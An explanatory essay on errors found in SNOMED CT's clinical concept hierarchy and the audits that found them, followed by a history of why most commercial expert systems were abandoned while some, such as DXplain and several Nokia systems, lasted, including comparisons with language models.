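Rector and colleagues found the errors while preparing two applications, when they examined the hierarchy above the concepts in the Core Problem List Subset. *The UMLS-CORE project* (Fung, McDonald and Srinivasan, 2010) describes the subset's source, a collection of 76,237 terms from six large healthcare institutions. The subset is a selection of diagnoses that doctors often record, so the errors involved common diseases. For example, SNOMED CT did not classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease, although it is one of the main forms of that disease.

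To confirm a suspected cause, the researchers changed it in their own copy, ran the classifier again and checked that the change had the intended effects and no others. This is strong evidence of where each error came from, but it does not give an error rate. They described the study as a preliminary "experiment of opportunity" and concluded that their applications could not use the hierarchies without significant modification.

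Bodenreider and colleagues, at the National Library of Medicine and three universities, checked all 269,864 current concepts in the January 2004 release of SNOMED CT against seven principles of good classification.

| Feature | All concepts or pairs | Disorders only |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with more than one parent | 27.7% | 45.9% |
| Concepts with only one child, among those with any | 31.5% | 27.1% |
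| Parent–child pairs with no recorded difference in attributes | 51.4% | 24.3% |

The figure for pairs without a recorded difference is high partly because SNOMED CT recorded no distinguishing attributes for organisms, substances and some other categories. Even among disorders, about a quarter of the pairs had no recorded difference that the classifier could use to distinguish the child from its parent, so someone had to place those children by hand.

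These figures count warning signs, and many of the flagged concepts are correct. In 7,226 pairs, for example, the child lacked an attribute or value that its parent had. In one such pair, which is medically correct, the parent "subjective visual disturbance" can have a sudden or gradual onset, but its child "sudden visual loss" can only be sudden.

A concept with only one child can be more revealing. The only child of "congenital absence of liver" was "congenital absence of lobe of liver". SNOMED CT gave "total" absence of the liver as another name for the parent, so the link implied that anyone born without one lobe had no liver. The attributes of the two concepts were consistent with each other and did not reveal the mistake. Bodenreider and colleagues noticed it only because a parent with a single child seemed odd.

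Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, compared the terminology with DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology, and found that is-a links were mixed up with other relations, mostly part-of. They concluded that the errors impeded formal reasoning. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* found 852 patterns in how editors had combined attributes in definitions, 92 per cent of them in the hierarchies for clinical findings and procedures. Some variety is necessary, since an operation and a scan need different attributes, but some of it may come from editors who left out or duplicated attributes, and a better logic would not correct those mistakes.

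### Errors that the classifier missed

Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, examined two errors in detail to find out why the classifier had missed them. Reviewers had found both by checking small groups of similar concepts.

In the first, SNOMED CT listed amputation specimens and surgical excision samples as siblings. The former should have been a kind of the latter, because amputation is a kind of excision, the surgical removal of tissue. Both had full definitions, but these referred to the procedures "amputation" and "excision", and SNOMED CT lacked the link between those procedures too. When Wei and Bodenreider added that one link to their copy and reclassified it, the classifier automatically placed amputation specimens under surgical excision samples.

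The second was a duplicate. "Leukocyte" is another name for a white blood cell, but SNOMED CT listed "leukocyte specimen" as a child of "white blood cell sample". Only the parent had a full definition, so the classifier could not infer that the two were equivalent. It did so once Wei and Bodenreider marked the child's definition as complete.

Classifying the whole terminology took about 17 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer with 4 GB of memory, so the worst-case complexity results that had worried the designers of description logics were not the obstacle. The classifier missed both errors because they contradicted nothing else in the terminology.

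### Choosing a code

Duplicates and near-duplicates also make it harder to record diagnoses consistently. SNOMED CT had one concept for a closed fracture of the skull and another for a closed fracture of the skull without intracranial injury. Bodenreider and colleagues argued that both referred to the same kind of fracture and differed only in what the doctor knew about associated injuries. Two careful coders could read the same notes and choose different codes. None of these audits measured how often this happens, because they examined the terminology, not how coders used it.

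Coders can also choose a code from the wrong hierarchy. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* warns that some cancer diagnoses may be recorded under codes for abnormal tissue, which are meant for laboratory reports. A search limited to the disorder hierarchy would miss those patients.

Hospitals have started to use language software to help choose concepts. *From Admission to Discharge*, a 2025 article, describes how the Hospital Clínic de Barcelona used a language-processing tool to help set up a coded list of patients' health problems. The hospital compared the Spanish edition with the Core Problem List Subset on 160 common discharge diagnoses and chose the subset, which had 6,143 concepts. A shorter list gives both people and software fewer near-duplicates to choose between. The hospital then added codes that other services needed, such as those for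 referrals and pathology. SNOMED International's notice about its annual report for 2025 also mentions the adoption of AI across the organisation as a direction for future development.

The accuracy of such a tool would be a poor guide to the quality of the hierarchy. Even if a language model picked the right code for every embolism in a thousand discharge letters, those patients would still appear in a search for soft tissue disorders if the is-a links put them there. A model could also help with auditing, for example by suggesting that "leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample" are duplicates. A fair test of such auditing would have to count false alarms as well as errors found, because a harmless pair such as visual disturbance and sudden visual loss can also look suspicious.

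### Repairs and the case for the defence

When an Australian blog on health computing reprinted the conclusions of Rector and colleagues, a commenter defended SNOMED CT. The commenter wrote that its maintainers already knew of many inconsistencies, including the one about heart attacks, which was in their issue tracker. Other large terminologies, the commenter added, had similar problems that were harder to see because nobody had written down what the categories meant. A further comment said repairs were slow because member countries had to agree on each solution and perhaps ten people in the world knew enough about medicine, logic and SNOMED to make the changes properly.

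Rector and colleagues largely agreed about the value of the logic. They called it "both part of the problem and part of the solution", because correcting a root error usually repairs similar errors throughout the terminology. Their study had taken less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team with good tools could check the whole Core Problem List Subset in under two years.

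The record on repairs is mixed. Schulz and colleagues complained that errors another group had reported were still there nearly three years later. SNOMED International eventually reworked the anatomy of the abdomen, a word with several meanings in everyday medical use. Its January 2020 release retired a structure called "abdomen and/or pelvis". Find-A-Code's *Pelvis and lower extremities 416631005* shows that a similar structure, "pelvis and/or lower extremity", was retired in July 2021. No documentation links either change to the criticism by Rector and colleagues, but both removed categories whose names could mislead.

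Repairs also make work for everyone who uses the old codes, which is one reason for caution. After the abdominal changes, the maintainers of DICOM, the standard for medical images, had to draw up a proposal to replace the retired codes in its documents. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) lists as known issues those whose cause the maintainers understand and whose solution they have agreed on but not yet applied. The reasons given for the delay include a lack of time in the monthly editing cycle and the risk of destabilising the terminology. That release still uses the three-concept scheme for anatomy.

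A stronger defence is that many users hardly need the hierarchy. A doctor who records an embolism wants the next doctor to read "embolism", and the categories above it make no difference. In its guidance, SNOMED International accepts this limited use and describes storing SNOMED codes behind a hospital's existing screens as a possible low-risk step towards fuller use. Rector and colleagues anticipated the argument that clinicians would ignore odd categories several levels up. They replied that software and searches must follow the links literally, and that postcoordination is only as reliable as the classification beneath it.

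How much an error matters therefore depends on the search. If a researcher searches for diabetes and everything below it, the result is not affected by diabetes also being under the abdomen. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the hierarchy this way to define groups of patients, because the definitions are short and other researchers can reproduce them. It adds that researchers should check whether the subtypes match what they mean, since someone studying diabetes may not want to include diabetes in pregnancy.

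Missing links in the hierarchy can do more harm in ordinary searches than strange ones like the one in the title of Rector and colleagues' paper. A researcher will probably notice and remove a foot injury in a list of pelvic disorders. But when heart attacks were not classified under ischaemic heart disease, a search for that disease and its subtypes would have missed patients whose records said only "myocardial infarction", and the researcher could not have seen the omission from the results.

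## Why most expert systems were abandoned and some lasted

SNOMED CT stayed in use despite serious errors in its hierarchy, while many expert systems that did their jobs well disappeared within a few years. Brittle knowledge representation was therefore probably not the only reason for the decline. People who studied the industry also blamed expensive hardware, inflated expectations, the end of government money and the loss of key staff. Some pioneers think expert systems seemed to decline partly because they continued under other names.

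### A follow-up of the first commercial systems

The most direct evidence comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which followed up systems that companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, tracked down an important subset by telephone and collected detailed information on each. By 1992 companies had abandoned or stopped using most of these systems, but about a third continued to thrive.

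Managerial factors mattered most in the systems' short lives: users did not accept a system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Missed technical or economic targets did not seem to explain why the systems were short-lived.

This counts against the simplest version of the brittleness explanation, in which companies dropped expert systems because they gave bad advice. It is weaker evidence against the other half of McCarthy's complaint, that the systems were hard to extend, because a program can meet every target its owners set and still be very hard to change two years later. Losing a developer also does much less damage if a newcomer can understand the rules. The programmer who inherited the Hubble telescope system could not see what a new rule might affect, and a manager might have recorded that as a staffing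 problem.

The survival rate is also hard to judge without a figure for ordinary business software of the same age, because companies abandon that too.

### Lisp machines and the companies that sold tools

Many expert-system tools were written in Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research, and ran best on expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. A 1985 projection put the AI market at about $4.2 billion in 1990. The largest part, nearly $1.6 billion, was for AI computers, about twice the amount for expert systems. According to Gill, a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

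The hardware companies suffered badly, but their customers did not necessarily give up on expert systems. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), an annual review in a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, reported that several tool vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988, when the Lisp companies realised how few firms would buy their products. Over the same years, the firms that used expert systems grew steadily more confident. They were moving to personal computers and mainframes, and sales of mainframe tools doubled in a year, from about $11 million to $22 million. By the newsletter's count, several hundred substantial systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use.

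Its readers managed and developed expert systems, so it had some reason to be optimistic. It called its own methods "less than scientific", and its forecasts had been too high. It had forecast that vendors would sell 400 mainframe tools in 1989, but later put the number at about 237. Still, sales of these tools were growing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the collapse of the Lisp machine caused the decline of expert systems.

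Lisp workstations mattered little in Britain. A survey of British businesses by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins for the Alvey programme supported an earlier conclusion that shells for personal computers dominated the market. The price of Lisp machines therefore cannot explain why British companies abandoned programs that ran on office PCs.

Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, studied the vendors through company histories and more than twenty interviews. Many founders came from universities and had little management experience. They confused selling products with selling consultancy, overlooked the shift to personal computers, and offered general tools to customers who lacked the expertise to use them. The last mistake is connected with knowledge acquisition, because a company that bought a shell still had to find an expert, a knowledge engineer and months of their time.

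### Government money and high expectations

The historian Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes the boom as a bubble that governments had helped to inflate. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States to present Japan's Fifth Generation project as a major economic threat, and called for a national plan. By 1984 some researchers were uneasy. Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who built XCON) described a worst case at that year's main American AI conference, in which the military's programme collapsed, Japan lost interest, every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Haigh thinks this is close to what had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA, the American military's research agency, abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

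This account explains the timing well, since funding and publicity declined together, but it explains less about what happened inside companies. The 1990 newsletter estimated that defence and other government agencies made up only 24 per cent of expert system use, compared with 34 per cent for manufacturing and 18 per cent for finance. An insurer that had paid for its own system did not lose it when DARPA changed its plans, although its managers may have lost interest once AI went out of fashion.

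Haigh also compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and both reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Database companies thrived and their products became standard for corporate data, so academic founders and bold claims are not enough to make a technology fail.

Haigh attributes the difference to skills. Companies that bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, while a shortage of AI specialists was driving up wages. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, which few other companies could have afforded.

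Part of that cost arose because a new rule can change what existing rules do, as XCON's maintainers knew. By contrast, adding a customer record to a database does not change how the database treats the old ones.

### Where the rules themselves were the problem

Banks' expert systems for detecting credit card fraud apparently failed because they became too hard to maintain. According to a reply in a 2005 discussion on an online AI forum, the banks used rules written from experts' experience, and at first these systems did as well as anything else available. But criminals changed their methods, so the developers kept adding rules. Once there were hundreds or thousands, the systems' behavior depended largely on how the rules interacted, and each correction eventually introduced as many faults as it removed.

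Competing systems learned from records of past transactions. When fraud changed, their owners retrained them on newer records without making them more complicated. HNC Software came to dominate the market with such systems. Citi was almost alone in keeping a system built mainly on hand-written rules, and it needed a large staff to retire old rules and manage the rest.

This is the recollection of one writer who plainly preferred learned systems, but it fits what DEC's maintainers found in XCON. The fault was in how the rules interacted, and a better concept hierarchy would not have removed it.

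There is less evidence that companies gave up expert systems because the programs couldn't detect problems beyond their knowledge. A commenter on *AI memories*, a Software Memories blog post by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, wrote that programs for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their knowledge bases. But the commenter had worked for a competitor, and added that the best of these programs could process only a couple of network changes per second, far too few for real use. At that speed, the programs would have lost their customers even if they had reliably detected problems they couldn't solve.

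The trouble with legal expert systems may have begun with a simplistic view of law. *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* argues that lawyers were keen on these systems because their training had taught them to see law as a set of rules. If that view is wrong, a program can encode every rule correctly and still miss much of what lawyers do.

These accounts mostly attribute the abandonment of expert systems to problems with rules, staffing and sales, and contain little about concept hierarchies. That does not show that hierarchies were sound, because a simple rule-based program has little hierarchy that could fail, and D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the British systems in use were relatively simple in form and scope.

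### Rules under other names

At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Feigenbaum recalled that his colleagues had started to say "knowledge-based systems" instead of "expert systems" as early as the mid-1980s. Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the programme committee of a conference on AI applications, said that authors wrote less and less about expert systems because everybody used them, just as they did not mention that they had written a program in Fortran.

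Companies also kept using inference engines for "business rules", which determine, for example, who qualifies for a discount or when a payment needs approval. Neuron Data, which sold expert-system tools in the 1980s, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. Feigenbaum's example was Mobileye, which makes cameras for self-driving cars. Its chief executive had said that cameras were not enough for safe driving, and that he had 600 people writing rules and planned to have 1,000.

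The number of systems that survived in this way is unknown. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use. Of the papers, 97 per cent dated from 1986 or later, so companies were still reporting new applications while the tool vendors were failing. But people tend to publish their successes, and a paper about a new system is not evidence that the system lasted.

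The rules that survived often did less ambitious work. HNC's fraud detector, for example, used a learned model to judge transactions and a layer of rules to comply with the law, such as a limit on how soon the bank could contact a customer again about the same suspicion. These rules recorded a regulator's decisions, so nobody had to extract them from an expert. A writer who described the system concluded that rules are good for compliance but that other methods capture expertise better.

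A vendor of control systems for mineral-processing plants disagreed in the same thread. It said that rules were the core of its products, alongside learned models, and that systems it had installed in Mexico in 1986 and the Philippines in 1987 were still running. Its engineers grouped the rules by the physical layout of the plant, and had learned to use about a quarter as many rules as in some of their earlier systems.

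### Eight systems at Nokia

In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) describe eight systems that they and their colleagues at Nokia's research centre developed from 1986 onwards.

| System | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants and similar structures | A separate company took it over in 1989 and still sold it |
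| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface remained in use |
| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | A separate company took it over in 1992 |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Limited trial use until 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | In use until about 1997 |
| DMG | Finding faults in radio links | In use until about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documentation | Still in use |
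| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans for a bank | Possibly still in use |

DXCON configured several hundred telephone exchanges. Nokia stopped using it when the market for fixed-line exchanges shrank, and a better knowledge base could not have prevented that decision.

RFT's history is closer to the standard complaint. Its developers collected design rules from experienced engineers so that less experienced ones could use them. They built a prototype fairly easily but struggled to keep the rules up to date. Engineers also changed their goals during a design, and the automatic method could not accommodate this.

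Nurminen and colleagues concluded that if-then rules were the wrong way to represent engineering knowledge and harder to maintain than most alternatives. They had better results with a hierarchy of frames, which outlasted the rules. In NICAD, each valve or pipe was a frame whose slots held its measurements and materials, and a slot could contain a formula that depended on other slots. If an engineer changed one measurement, the program recalculated everything that depended on it, like a three-dimensional spreadsheet. A second hierarchy recorded which parts made up the whole plant.

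MATIAS, the exception, had a few thousand if-then rules. This format suited the subject because the bank's loan policies and the state's regulations were already written as rules, but the rule base was still hard to check and maintain.

Of the eight systems, only MATIAS and DMG had the narrow scope often recommended for expert systems. Nurminen and colleagues argue that a narrow system is more vulnerable to change in its subject, because a new technology can move the whole problem outside its coverage. Their broader systems produced rough or partial designs for an expert to finish. Seven of the eight supported experts instead of replacing them, and users often preferred a good graphical interface to more automation.

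The sample is small, and the developers were judging their own work. They also chose systems that had been in use for a long time, so they had no early failures for comparison.

### Four diagnostic programs in 1994

Better measurements exist for medical diagnosis programs. In a trial published in 1994, ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered the summaries into four commercial programs: DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

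The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 per cent, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of the suggestions on a program's list were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. But each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant.

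A program with this record would be dangerous if used on its own, but it could be quite useful to a doctor who knew which suggestions to ignore. The researchers recommended it only for such doctors.

### DXplain and the language models of 2024

DXplain is still in use. The Laboratory of Computer Science at Massachusetts General Hospital began it in 1984 and has maintained it since. A user enters a patient's findings, and the program ranks the diseases that might explain them. It has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, with weighted links between them, much like INTERNIST-I's profiles.

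Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared DXplain with two general-purpose language models, ChatGPT version 4 and Gemini 1.5, which they tested in March 2024. They used 36 difficult, unpublished cases, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. A system succeeded on a case if the right diagnosis was among its first 25 suggestions.

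| System | With laboratory results | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain, all findings | 26 of 36 (72%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| DXplain, only findings that doctors thought relevant | 23 (64%) | 18 (50%) |
| ChatGPT | 23 (64%) | 15 (42%) |
| Gemini | 21 (58%) | 14 (39%) |

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant. The hospital's parent organisation nevertheless announced the study under the headline *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, a stronger claim than 36 cases can support. Allowing 25 suggestions was also generous. With laboratory results, the right diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in 14 cases for DXplain, 13 for ChatGPT and 8 for Gemini.

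DXplain had human help that the language models did not need. It accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so three doctors marked the findings in each case, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into those terms. The doctors agreed closely on what counted as a finding but not on which findings were relevant. In a sample of the cases, half of the findings that any doctor called relevant were called relevant by only one doctor.

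The language models' scores may also have depended on how the researchers used them. Feldman and colleagues mention another researcher who gave ChatGPT the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis among its first six suggestions in 61 per cent of them. In Feldman and colleagues' test, the right diagnosis was among ChatGPT's first five suggestions in only 36 per cent of cases. One extra suggestion is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

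Newer models have since replaced both of those tested, so the comparison does not show whether DXplain would still do better. The same caution applies to *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, which used 5,213 published reports of genetic diseases. Exomiser, a conventional diagnostic program, ranked the right disease first in 35.5 per cent of them, and the best of seven language models did so in 23.6 per cent. The researchers described the patients' symptoms with terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a hand-built hierarchy of abnormalities, so a concept hierarchy was still useful in this field.

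DXplain missed nine cases however the findings were entered, and Feldman and colleagues did not attribute any of the misses to a disease being in the wrong category. Some patients had a rare disease but only vague signs such as fever and chills, and the program favours common diseases in such cases. In one case, the profile for cryoglobulinaemia, a disease in which certain proteins clump together in cold blood, lacked an abnormal protein that the patient had. Myers had warned about this kind of omission in INTERNIST-I. In another case, a patient with a torn aorta had been in pain for three weeks, and DXplain counted the long duration too heavily against that diagnosis.

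They also point out that DXplain's knowledge base contained all 36 diagnoses. The study therefore tested how well the program ranked diseases it covered, not how it would handle a disease missing from its knowledge base.

DXplain and the language models often failed on different patients. DXplain found the right diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases under at least one way of entering the findings, and one or both language models found it in six of the other nine, for a combined total of 33. The DXplain team would like to combine the two methods. Its early work suggests that a language model can reliably turn a doctor's notes into DXplain's vocabulary, which would remove the slow translation step.

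### What the survivors had in common

Human review of the output is a more consistent feature of the surviving systems than narrow scope. DXplain covers most of medicine, and most of Nokia's systems were broad. DXplain's doctors and Nokia's engineers could discard a bad suggestion, so a mistake at the edge of the program's knowledge usually wasted only a little time. The programs were still brittle, but their users could tolerate it. Human review cannot be enough for a system to survive, though, because MYCIN also left the final decision to a doctor and was never used on the wards.

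Long-term support mattered at least as much. One laboratory has maintained DXplain for four decades, and Cyc has had an owner willing to keep funding it, whatever its results. Feigenbaum thought the longest-lived expert system was probably AARON, a painting program that the artist Harold Cohen began in about 1973. It grew to 15,000 rules. Cohen was its expert, knowledge engineer and maintainer until he died in 2016, so nobody else had to take it over during that time.

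A study of 130 systems at the chemical company DuPont, summarised by Nurminen and colleagues, found that systems that addressed important problems were more likely to succeed. The difficulty of the problem made no clear difference, but most of the systems were very small, so few of the problems can have been very hard.

The best representation depended on the subject. Weighted links suit diseases because signs vary from patient to patient, and an untypical case of hepatitis is still hepatitis. Strict structures suited NICAD and AT&T's configurator because engineers had decided what each part was and how it fitted the others. A nonstandard pipe is a new product that someone can add to the catalogue.

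Mathematics takes this further. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its main library, Mathlib, is a very large hand-built collection of definitions and theorems. Mathlib also has a polyhierarchy. Every field is a ring, for example, so any theorem about rings also applies to fields. Nobody will discover a ring that breaks the rules for rings, because mathematicians chose those rules as the definition of a ring. If a contributor changes a definition, Lean rechecks the proofs that depend on it and reports the ones that fail. XCON's maintainers did not have this safeguard. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation in algebra that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that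 month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

A large formal library can therefore grow for years without becoming unreliable, provided its concepts have exact definitions. But like SNOMED CT's classifier, Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended problem, so a person still has to read them.
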